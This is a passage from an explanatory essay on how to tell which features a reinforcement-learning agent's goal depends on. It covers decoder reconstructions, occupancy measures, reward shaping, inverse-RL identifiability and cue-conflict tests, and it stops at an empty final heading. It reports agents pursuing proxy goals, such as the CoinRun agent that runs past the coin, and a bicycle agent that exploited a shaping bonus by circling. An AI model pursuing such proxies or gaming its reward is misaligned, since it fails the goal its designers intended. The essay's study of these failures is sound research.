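Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, replaced Dreamer's decoder with a training task in which the model picks out the true future image features from a set that includes false ones. The experiment covered only three tasks, with three runs of each. The two agents performed about equally on plain backgrounds. With coloured balls moving behind the robot, the new agent matched or beat Dreamer on two tasks, and with natural videos it was far better on all three. But a third agent, which also had no decoder and learned to predict an averaged copy of its own encoder's output, barely improved even with the coloured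 balls. Removing the pixel loss therefore makes an agent robust only if its replacement favours the right features.

These experiments show that reconstructing the pixels and solving the task can compete for a network's capacity. They all measure how well agents earn the designers' reward, and they don't test what goals the trained agents have learned.

### Features an agent draws but doesn't need

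A feature can also appear in the reconstruction without affecting the agent's decisions, as the wallpaper might. *STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case, an environment with no reward in which a geometric shape appears in front of random video frames. Actions change the shape's form, size and colour, but its position is random at every step, so knowing the position doesn't help predict anything later.

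The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to read these features from each model's state. DreamerV3's state contained the position almost exactly. But after the model had predicted 15 steps ahead, the probes could no longer read the shape's form reliably, although the form was predictable. DreamerV3 had learned the position because the decoder needed it to draw the shape in the right place. There was no reward, so the model could not have kept the position for the sake of a goal.

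STARWM, the researchers' own model, uses attention to select which parts of the image enter its state. It discarded most of the information about the shape's position when that position was random, but kept the position when the shape moved predictably. So the model can filter out unpredictable features, but that is different from selecting the features a goal depends on.

In a task where a simulated cheetah must run, TaskSense's attention map highlights the legs and suppresses the torso. A sparsity penalty encourages the map to cover little of the image, while an inverse dynamics loss encourages it to keep whatever helps predict the agent's actions. But as Tomar and colleagues point out, the reward in a locomotion task depends only on the robot's centre of mass. The legs matter because they move it. Islam and Huber acknowledge that they treat features relevant to control as interchangeable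 with features relevant to the task, and that this can direct attention to the wrong things.

A decoder can also learn to draw what a particular policy responds to. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) covers parts of the image, measures how the controller's output changes, and gives the most influential pixels more weight in the reconstruction loss. A second loss penalises the model if the controller acts differently on the reconstructed image than on the original. Both losses depend on the policy only through its actions. In the corridor, the coin's metal changes neither agent's actions, so the method would not favour drawing the metal correctly, even for the coin agent.

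### Why reconstruction still helps agents learn

Despite these problems, reconstruction is often a very good way to train an agent. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks, blocking either reward and value prediction or image reconstruction from shaping its representation. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports an earlier test of how the image and reward losses affect DreamerV2's scores. Blocking the image loss from shaping the representation lowered the score on 51 games, raised it on 3 and made no difference on 1. Blocking the reward loss in the same way lowered the score on 22 games, raised it on 15 and made no difference on 18.

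One reason is that every image provides thousands of numbers to learn from, while rewards may be rare. An agent that has never opened the corridor's door has no reward to predict, but it can still learn to represent the key by reconstructing it. Tomar and colleagues found that when rewards were rare and the background was distracting, reconstructing only the robot on a black background was enough for good performance. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) also restricted reconstruction to the task-relevant parts of the image. With exact masks for those parts, the agent did as well in distracting scenes as it would have without distractions. But people decided what the masks should include, so the reconstructed images show what the researchers considered relevant.

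Methods without a decoder can lose information the agent needs. On the survival game Crafter, *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) reports a score of 14.5% for DreamerV3 and 3.2% for a Dreamer agent without the reconstruction loss. MuDreamer, which also doesn't reconstruct pixels, scored 7.3%. The paper's own method predicts a learned representation of the image instead of its pixels and scored 16.2%, so reconstruction can be replaced.

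STARWM's default version keeps a decoder but selects what enters its state without using reward, and it can also lose something important. In one task, a robot arm must reach a target that doesn't move. With continuous video in the background, the default version scored 391, while a version that also used reward to guide its attention scored 789. The default version attended to the video because, like the target, the video stayed recognisable from one frame to the next.

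Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied agents trained on the game CoinRun with PPO, which doesn't reconstruct images. Their results suggest that the agents' internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. An agent trained to reconstruct images might represent the coin and still have the same goal as these agents.

Pixel reconstruction is useful in training partly because it doesn't favour features tied to one reward. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* suggests that representations less specific to past rewards may generalise better to new situations. But if a representation can serve many goals, it is weak evidence that the agent has any particular one.

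### What a redrawn image can show

A reconstructed image can still show that a feature is available to the policy. Suppose someone changes only the coin's metal, and the decoder then draws a gold coin instead of a silver one. If the decoder's only input is the state that the actor also uses, that state must encode the coin's metal. The actor could therefore use this information, but it might not.

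A single accurate picture does not show that the state contains information about a feature. If every coin in training had been gold, the decoder could have learned to draw a gold coin at the end of every corridor, even if the state contained nothing about the metal. To rule this out, one can change the feature and check whether the picture changes with it.

A decoder can also reconstruct details from inputs that the policy never receives. STARWM's decoder combines the state with one such input, a separate background stream, so its pictures could show the wallpaper perfectly even if the policy had no access to the colour.

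A feature missing from the picture may still be in the state, since the decoder may have left it out because drawing it would barely have reduced the loss. MuDreamer has an optional decoder that learns to draw from the state without influencing what the state contains. In scenes with video backgrounds, it drew the robot's body correctly against a blurred or single-coloured background. This suggests that the model had discarded much of the video, but a better decoder might have recovered more.

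Other networks that use the same state can show what the decoder leaves out. Suppose the decoder draws every coin in the same yellow, but the reward predictor predicts a reward of 10 for a gold coin and 1 for a silver one. If the two inputs differ only in the coin's metal, the state must encode the metal even though the reconstructed image doesn't show it.

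## Why visit counts do not show what an agent cares about

One could record where an agent goes instead of looking at the images it can redraw. But its visits depend on the layout of the environment as well as on its goal, and agents with different goals can make exactly the same visits. So if an agent fetches a key in every episode and then collects a coin, we can't conclude from those visits alone that it cares about keys and coins.

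### What an occupancy measure contains

A policy's occupancy measure ρ gives how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a)

Suppose the agent starts the corridor without the key, three steps before the door. The agent is on the starting square at steps 0 and 4, on the key's square at step 2, in the doorway at step 7 and at the coin at step 10. With γ = 0.9, its discounted visit counts are about 1.66 for the starting square, 0.81 for the key's square, 0.48 for the doorway and 0.35 for the coin.

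If we know the reward function, we can calculate the agent's expected total reward from these numbers by multiplying each state's reward by its discounted visits and adding up the results. A gold coin contributes 10 × 0.35, or about 3.5, which is the value of the starting state without the key. Inferring the rewards from the visits is much harder.

On the states an agent visits, the occupancy measure contains the same information as the policy. To recover the policy, divide the measure for one action by the total for all actions in that state:

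π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′)

If the occupancy measure ρ is 0.3 for going left from a square and 0.1 for going right, the policy goes left there three times out of four. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses the same ratio with plain counts. The share of visits to s on which the agent takes a approaches π(a | s) as the visits accumulate. Conversely, the policy, the environment and the distribution of starting states together determine the occupancy measure. For a state the agent never visits, the ratio is 0/0, so the measure does not show what the agent would do there.

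The coin agent and the end agent follow the same policy in the corridor, so they have the same occupancy measure. We can't tell them apart using any statistic based on that measure, however long we watch.

### Visits without value, and value without visits

Both agents have more than twice as many discounted visits to the key's square as to the coin, even though the key matters to them only as a means. Without discounting, the counts are one each for the key's square, the doorway and the coin, and two for the starting square, which the agent passes again only because the key lies behind it. A place that many routes pass through will generally have a high count, whatever the agent's destination.

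Features that always occur together have equal visit counts. In the corridor, the agent reaches the coin exactly as often as it reaches the end, whichever of the two it is pursuing.

A visit count of zero is the least informative. Suppose an open side room lies one step from the starting square, and entering it would end the episode. The coin agent never goes in. In a silver corridor without the key, it passes up the room for a coin worth 1 that is ten steps away. If it acts optimally, the room is worth at most the coin's discounted value, 0.9⁹ or about 0.39, but there is no lower limit. The count would be zero whether the agent mildly liked the room, was indifferent to it or valued it at −1,000.

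*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. An optimal agent's trajectories are consistent with widely varying rewards for unvisited states, but not with rewards that would make it worthwhile to leave the visited states.

### CoinRun with the coin in a new place

These problems arise with a real network in CoinRun, the video game from the first section. The agent starts at the left of a generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues gave it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the episode, and nothing for anything else. They trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. In all of them, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

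When the agent was then tested on levels with the coin in a random accessible place, it still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

During training, the agent had reached the coin, the end of the level and the wall equally often. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to separate it from the other two. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it each time, so the researchers describe its goal as moving right. But the critic's value estimate was highest when the agent was just left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic, which are parts of one network, had learned different proxies for the coin from the same visits.

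In further training runs, the researchers varied how often the coin was in a random place. With random coins in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed the coin far less often in testing, and more randomisation reduced the misses further. Yet the number of coin visits in training can hardly have changed, because even a policy that ignored the coin would have missed it in at most 2% of the training levels. Two agents could therefore have almost the same visit counts in training but behave very differently in testing.

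*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can produce a policy that pursues only a proxy, such as reaching the end of the level, if the proxy can conflict with the true goal in only a small share of training levels. Call this share α, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues only the proxy then loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average return, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at such a policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, an α of 2% was enough to make a large difference.

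In the same paper, Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training against an adversary that chooses the levels where the policy has the most regret, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible. If a policy ignores the coin, the adversary can keep choosing levels where the coin is out of the way, however rare they were originally. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available levels. In their grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on a fixed mixture, but some of the resulting agents still pursued the proxy. The approach also needs a correct reward signal in the rare levels.

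### Counting coins against a baseline

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the number of coins it collects means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed visible coins less often than this baseline predicted. If both counts used the same policy, skill at dodging enemies can't explain the gap, so seeing a coin may have slightly changed the agent's route. That would show that its actions respond to coins, but not that coins are its goal.

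Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their standard agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline agent that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's score therefore does not show that it wants coins and often fails to get them.

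Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.63 percentage points plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Their baseline is a random agent, which can't separate skill from interest in the coin because it has neither. A better control is to run the trained agent with an invisible coin. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the two papers' scores aren't comparable, because the baselines differ.

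They therefore looked at what the standard agent did in individual levels. In one, it had passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it. They also used a proprietary algorithm to train an agent to go for the coin. This agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person told it which was correct, and it trained on that one. In the same position at the wall, this agent went back for the coin.

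Over all the test levels, the new agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. So an agent trained to pursue the coin and one that ran past it differed by less than 13 percentage points in how often they reached it. Their behavior at the wall distinguishes them much more clearly.

Another of their levels shows why low counts are hard to interpret. The standard agent stayed on the left, away from some monsters, and never touched them. Monsters don't reduce the reward in CoinRun, but touching one ends the level. The agent probably avoided them because they could stop it from reaching the right. An observer who didn't know the rules might think that monsters were part of its goal, or might conclude from the contact count alone that they played no part in its behaviour.

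### A wallpaper term that changes no choice

Even if we could inspect the reward function an agent maximises and found a term for wallpaper in it, the agent might not care about wallpaper.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that designers add to speed up training, a practice called reward shaping. They begin with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. The agent receives an extra reward for each step from a state s to the next state s′:

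F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, as is every later term. If Φ is 0 after the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends only on the starting state, so the agent can't affect it.

In the corridor, let Φ be 5 in every red state until the episode ends and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, each step in a red corridor adds a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, except the last, which adds −5. If the agent has the key and reaches the coin in six steps, the first five added rewards come to about −2.05 after discounting and the last to about −2.95, for a total of −5. If the agent lacks the key and needs ten steps, the first nine come to about −3.06 and the last to about −1.94, which also total −5. If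 it stands still forever, the discounted added rewards again total −5.

Red corridors therefore have totals 5 lower than blue ones under this formula, but that doesn't imply a preference for blue. Suppose the agent starts in an unpapered hall, where Φ is 0, with one door to a red corridor and one to an otherwise identical blue one. Stepping into the red corridor brings an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The red corridor's lower total applies from the next step, so the difference of −5 is discounted to −4.5. The two cancel, so the agent has no reason to prefer either door. The wallpaper isn't goal-relevant for this agent, although the written reward changes with it at every step in a red corridor.

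The same holds at every choice the agent might face. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, derives this from the equation that defines the optimal action values:

Q*(s, a) = the average of [R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)] over next states s′

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q*, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives the corresponding equation for the shaped reward, whose solution is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The value of every action in s changes by the same amount, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Action values under any other policy shift by that amount too, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

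A plain bonus for red wallpaper doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose the agent gets an extra reward of 1 for every step it spends in a red corridor before it reaches the coin. If it has the key and the coin is silver, walking to the coin is worth about 5.2, while standing still forever is worth 10, so the agent would never collect the coin. Klassen describes a real case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

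Ng and colleagues proved that, unless designers know more about the environment, potential-based rewards are the only ones they can add without risking a change in the optimal policy. The added reward may be undetectable even from how the agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates are shifted by the potential. For a broad class of policies, the two learners also behave indistinguishably.

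We can't use one reward formula to determine which features an agent's goal depends on, because other formulas with different features lead to the same choices. We have to identify the goal-relevant features from the choices themselves.

### What one environment leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much an observer with unlimited data could learn from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. They assumed that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the observer knows both how the environment works and the rule the agent uses to turn rewards into actions. How much the observer can learn about the rewards depends heavily on this rule.

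An optimal agent's behaviour only shows which actions are best. Even if we see every optimal action in every state, we could assign each state any value we like and then find rewards to match. The rewards only have to make the optimal actions achieve exactly those values and all other actions fall short by any amount we choose.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its optimal action value), where β is a fixed positive number, so the odds between two actions show how much better one is than the other. Suppose β is 1 and the agent is at the start of the corridor with the key. If the coin is gold, stepping forward is worth about 1.01 more than stepping back, so the coin agent steps forward 2.7 times as often as it steps back. If the coin is silver, the difference is 0.10 and the ratio falls to 1.1.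 The end agent's ratio is 2.7 in both cases. With enough data, an observer could tell the two agents apart in the ordinary corridor.

This conclusion depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues warn that real data rarely fit such a model exactly. Even if the model is right, potential-based shaping doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so an observer still couldn't detect the wallpaper term. The observer also learns only the average reward for each action in each state, and so can't tell how the reward depends on the next state.

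Cao and colleagues measured how much of the reward function the policy leaves undetermined for a similar agent, one that gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. With 50 states and two actions, the reward function has 100 numbers. The policy provides only 50, because the two probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 50 are the values of the states, and any choice of values fits the observed policy. Any two choices give reward functions that differ by a shaping term.

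Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between whole episodes, including preferences between gambles, rule out every shaping term except those whose potential is the same in every starting state. Someone who judged episodes by the shaped formula would rank a finished blue episode above a finished red one, which would reveal the wallpaper term. A trained policy's behaviour doesn't reveal it, because the policy produces only actions and never chooses its starting state.

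These gaps matter most when someone uses the inferred reward in a new environment. In the corridor, a coin never changes from silver to gold, so the agent's behaviour there is compatible with any reward for a step in which one does. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, an inferred reward function can give any average reward to any action whose effects differ in the new environment. This holds even for methods that learn the exact action values in the old environment.

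### When the agent's competence is in doubt

These results all assume that we know how the agent chooses its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They model an agent as a reward function and a planner, any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Suppose an agent at a fork always takes silver over gold. It might prefer silver and choose well, or prefer gold and always choose the worse option. It might also have no preferences and follow a fixed rule.

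If the planner can be anything, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because we can pair any reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since an agent that maximises a reward and one that minimises its negative behave identically everywhere.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a policy does little to identify its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. An explanation that consists of the policy and a reward of zero needs almost no further information, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes very little extra code,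 so a sensible explanation is hardly simpler than its opposite. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language to make any explanation short.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that an observer of human behaviour must make assumptions about the person's rationality that behaviour alone can't justify. For a trained network, such assumptions have some independent support. Training rewarded the network for success, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that it is competent in the training environment. This support weakens as the test environment becomes less familiar.

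An agent can also be competent in training and mistaken about a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training, that it acts optimally on its beliefs, and that we know what it is trying to maximise. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Another drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. Two sets of beliefs can agree on everything the AI saw in training but favour opposite treatments for these patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI might expect one treatment to be anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the other.

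Bellot and colleagues show exactly when an observer can still rule out an action in a new situation. Roughly, this is easier if that situation was common in training. A surprising choice in a rare situation may therefore reflect a mistaken belief about what will happen rather than an unexpected goal.

### Several environments

Behaviour can still identify goals very well when those goals lead to different actions. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tested this on agents built from large language models, using 36 behavioural profiles and over 1.5 million sequences of behaviour. Networks given these sequences identified what the agents pursued with 98–100% accuracy. They reached at most 34% when identifying the agents' belief systems, which determine how an agent interprets its objective.

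If two goals lead to the same actions, we can distinguish them by changing the environment until the actions differ. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity between goals experimental, because further experiments can remove it.

Amin and Singh's procedure for recovering all the rewards requires complete control over where each action leads. They also consider an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed set of environments, such as mazes with different walls. At each round, the experimenter keeps every reward function that fits the behaviour so far and picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most, whatever the agent does. Amin and Singh prove that this needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan. But if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every available environment, no plan can tell them apart.

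Cao and colleagues show that policies from two environments can be enough to determine a reward function up to an added constant. They assume that two agents have the same reward function, both get the bonus for unpredictability, and differ in their discount rates or in where their actions lead. The result holds if the environments differ enough, in a sense the paper makes precise.

The wallpaper term shows why a second discount rate can help. The term gives −0.5 for each step in a red corridor and −5 for the last, values we chose so that it cancels at γ = 0.9. Suppose another agent has the same written reward but discounts by 0.5. When it is one step from a silver coin in a red corridor, collecting the coin brings 0.5 × 1 − 5 = −4.5, while waiting forever brings −1. It would therefore take the coin in a blue corridor but not in a red one. If we saw an agent with γ = 0.5 take the silver coin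 in both, we could reject this formula.

Changing a trained network's discount rate usually means training it again, and the new network may learn a different goal. Changing where actions lead is easier because the network can stay the same. However, Amin and Singh assume that rewards depend only on the state, and Cao and colleagues assume that they depend only on the state and action. If rewards may also depend on the next state, a shaping term still cancels in every environment with the same discount rate. That part of the formula remains unidentified, but it doesn't affect the agent's choices.

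Two environments can also be too similar to help. Cao and colleagues note that if the two provide nearly the same information, errors in the estimated policies can greatly change the inferred reward. Their condition fails altogether for some pairs, including any two versions of the corridor in which the wallpaper never changes.

Suppose the agent stays in the corridor forever after it collects the coin, and gets an extra reward of 1 at every step if the wallpaper is red. In a red corridor, the bonus adds 10 to its discounted total with γ = 0.9 and 2 with γ = 0.5, whatever the agent does. The bonus therefore changes none of the agent's choices at either value of γ, even if we move the key or the door. The shaping term also left every choice in the corridor unchanged. But if we add a lever that turns the wallpaper from blue to red, only the agent with the bonus has a reason to pull it.

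## Tests that separate features in the environment

Nobody can tell the coin agent from the end agent by watching them in the ordinary corridor. An experimenter who can rebuild the corridor can tell them apart with a cue-conflict test, an environment that separates features that went together during training, so the agent has to choose between them. A careful test has five steps.

1. List the candidate features. The list should include what the designers meant to reward, everything that was nearly always present when the reward came, and everything the agent needed in order to get it.
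2. For each pair of candidates, build an environment that offers one without the other.
3. Hold the means equal. Put both options equally far away, give the agent anything it needs to reach them, and swap their positions from trial to trial so that a habit of turning left doesn't look like a preference.
4. Count which option the agent reaches first over many layouts, and how often it reaches neither. Compare this with how often it would touch each option by accident. Then make the favoured option more costly and see whether the agent still takes it.
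5. Check that the agent is still competent, for example by comparing the time it needs with the time a random policy needs. The choices of an agent that wanders or gets stuck are weak evidence of its goal.

### The tests in the corridor

The coin and the end of the corridor always went together in training, so the first test should separate them. At a fork, one branch leads to a coin in an alcove and the other leads to the far end. Both are six steps away, and neither branch has a door. An agent that pursues the coin takes the first branch, and an agent that pursues the end takes the second. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of this kind.

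Next, both branches end in a coin, one gold and one silver, again at equal distance. If the agent takes gold in 20 trials out of 20 with the sides swapped at random, chance is a poor explanation, since an agent choosing at random would do this about once in a million times. A habit of taking gold only when it requires no extra steps would produce the same result, so the next test makes the gold branch longer.

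The key requires a different test because the agent has always needed it. The experimenter leaves the door open, which makes the key useless. With γ = 0.9 and a gold coin six steps ahead, walking straight to the coin is worth about 5.3, and fetching the key first is worth about 3.5. An agent that still fetches the key gives up 1.8 and reaches the key after two steps, so the key must be worth at least 1.8 / 0.9², or about 2.3, to make up for the loss. If the agent ignores the key, we learn only that it values the key at less than 2.3. In a silver corridor, the agent gives up a tenth as much by taking the detour, so the same test can detect a value as low as 0.23.

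An agent that fetches the key may value it, or it may follow a rule of turning back whenever it has no key. Moving the key can distinguish the two. An agent that valued the key at 3 would fetch it from two steps away but not from three, where the detour would lose it about 2.5 and the key would add only 3 × 0.9³, or about 2.2. An agent following the rule would turn back at any distance. The agent might also fetch the key because it failed to notice that the door was open, since in training the door opened only for an agent with the key. Starting the agent beyond the door rules this out.

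### A yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues ran a cue-conflict test in mazes. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so location did not predict the reward. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line, also placed at random. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise usually went to the gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. An agent that went to the nearer object would have reached the gem in little more than half of the trials, so this agent must often have gone to the gem when the line was nearer.

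Part of the preference may come from what the agent could see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that shrinking the picture to the 64 by 64 pixels the agent receives made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. If the two objects vanish independently, an agent with no preference that goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random when it sees both or neither, will reach the gem 65% of the time. Visibility could therefore explain some of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

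Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the test with small mazes, always-visible objects in pure colours, and no dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. These changes cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and its training mazes, and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured competence by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

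Most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The explanation is that computers store each pixel as a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is high in red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel and earn the same training reward. On a black background, a red line doesn't appear in the green channel, but a yellow gem does, so an agent that relies on the green channel will go to the gem regardless of any preference it has about shape. In the red channel, a red line looks exactly like the yellow one from training. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents on black backgrounds, those that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted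 for 56% of the variation in the second.

For many of these agents, the feature that mattered was a single colour channel, so "colour or shape" was a poor list of candidates. Which feature mattered also depended on the random seed. In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Langosco and colleagues saw their result in several training runs, but so few runs would rarely include such an exception.

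### Spare keys

In the keys-and-chests experiment, Langosco and colleagues separated collecting keys from opening chests, the goal the keys served. The agent collected even the keys it had no use for. The researchers suggest that training may have favoured keys because an agent comes across them more often than it gets rewards, and because collecting them was correlated with success.

The detours are weaker evidence of a preference for keys than they seem, because the researchers trained the agent with γ = 0.999, so a ten-step detour lowers the value of a later reward by only about 1%. In a stronger test, the agent would have to give up much more reward to collect spare keys. It did sometimes give up a lot of reward, when it spent the rest of an episode chasing the keys displayed in its inventory. That could mean keys attracted it strongly, or that it couldn't tell the display from the maze.

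### Testing for a goal at all

Step five of the procedure matters because a policy without a goal can also make lopsided choices. Langosco and colleagues' agent-versus-device test is meant to detect such policies. In their 20-by-20 gridworld, a device is a fixed rule that responds only to the type of square directly ahead: empty, wall, start or goal. An agent heads for a particular square but makes some of its moves at random. The calculation averages over all possible rules for the device and all possible target squares for the agent.

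The test distinguished a policy that kept walking to the goal's old position from one that got stuck. However, Langosco and colleagues generated both sets of paths with a script that imitated the successes and failures of trained agents. They did not apply the formula to a trained network, so the experiment shows only that it can sort artificial examples. The result also depends on which rules count as devices. Identifying the goal requires comparing the candidate goals, because a high probability of being an agent doesn't show which goal the policy has.

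### The preferences of 108 agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested far more pairs of objects. They trained 12 agents to reach a single goal object, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares, with one agent for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black goals, which added 96 agents with two stages of training, for a total of 108.

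In testing, each maze held two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent for 100 episodes on every pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Nothing in training required an agent's choices between pairs to be consistent. To find out whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score V, like a chess player's Elo rating, and assumed that

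P(the agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 200 points, for example, means that the agent chooses A about 76% of the time. The 24 scores can account for the 276 comparisons only if the choices roughly fit a single ranking. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict the preferred object in the rest, with 89.73% accuracy. This average covers a larger pool of 298 agents, some of which had also seen a distractor object in training, and excludes pairs in which the agent had almost no preference.

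Brown and Young measured each feature by averaging the scores of all objects that had it. An agent's preferences usually followed the shape of its training goal more than the colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross, for example, strongly preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, such as the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

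Preferences from earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and limited the preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. A list of candidate features should therefore include every feature that accompanied reward at any stage of the agent's training.

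### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences without looking at the network. Each object has a value v, the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. In a maze with objects a and b, the probability that the agent reaches a is

e^v(a) / (1 + e^v(a) + e^v(b)),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The model represents each training stage as a gradual improvement in how often the agent reaches its goal g, with a term that stops it from becoming perfect. If the stage runs to completion without a distractor, the goal's value ends at 1/τ. Brown and Young fitted τ to the data and got 0.698, so 1/τ is about 1.43. The value of anything else, x, changes by

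(1/τ − v(g)) × M(x, g) / M(g, g).

v(g) is the goal's value before the stage begins, and M measures how strongly training on one thing affects the value of another. M for two objects is the sum of M over pairs of their features. For the red cross, M(g, g) is about 12.6, of which 8.5 comes from the cross shape and 4.1 from red. The cross shape therefore gets about two thirds of any increase in value, and red gets the rest.

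The table applies this formula with the fitted numbers, starting from values of zero, which simplifies the full model slightly.

| Value after training | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Cross | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, total | 1.43 | 1.43 |

When the second agent begins to train on the red cross, it already values red, so the red cross starts at 0.60 instead of 0. This leaves less value for the cross shape to gain. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal learning "blocking". By the end, both agents value the red cross equally and should reach it equally often. But according to the model, the first agent prefers a blue cross to a red diamond, while the second prefers the red diamond.

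The model correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of the clearer cases, or 79% when Brown and Young removed the "neither" outcome and considered only the choice between the two objects. A version that used only the last training goal reached 77% and 72%, respectively. A version given all the goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model, so the order explains only a small part of the differences. When Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents far better than chance. But they trained only one network for each training history, so the results can't show how much the preferences would change with a different seed.

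### Why colour won in one study and shape in the other

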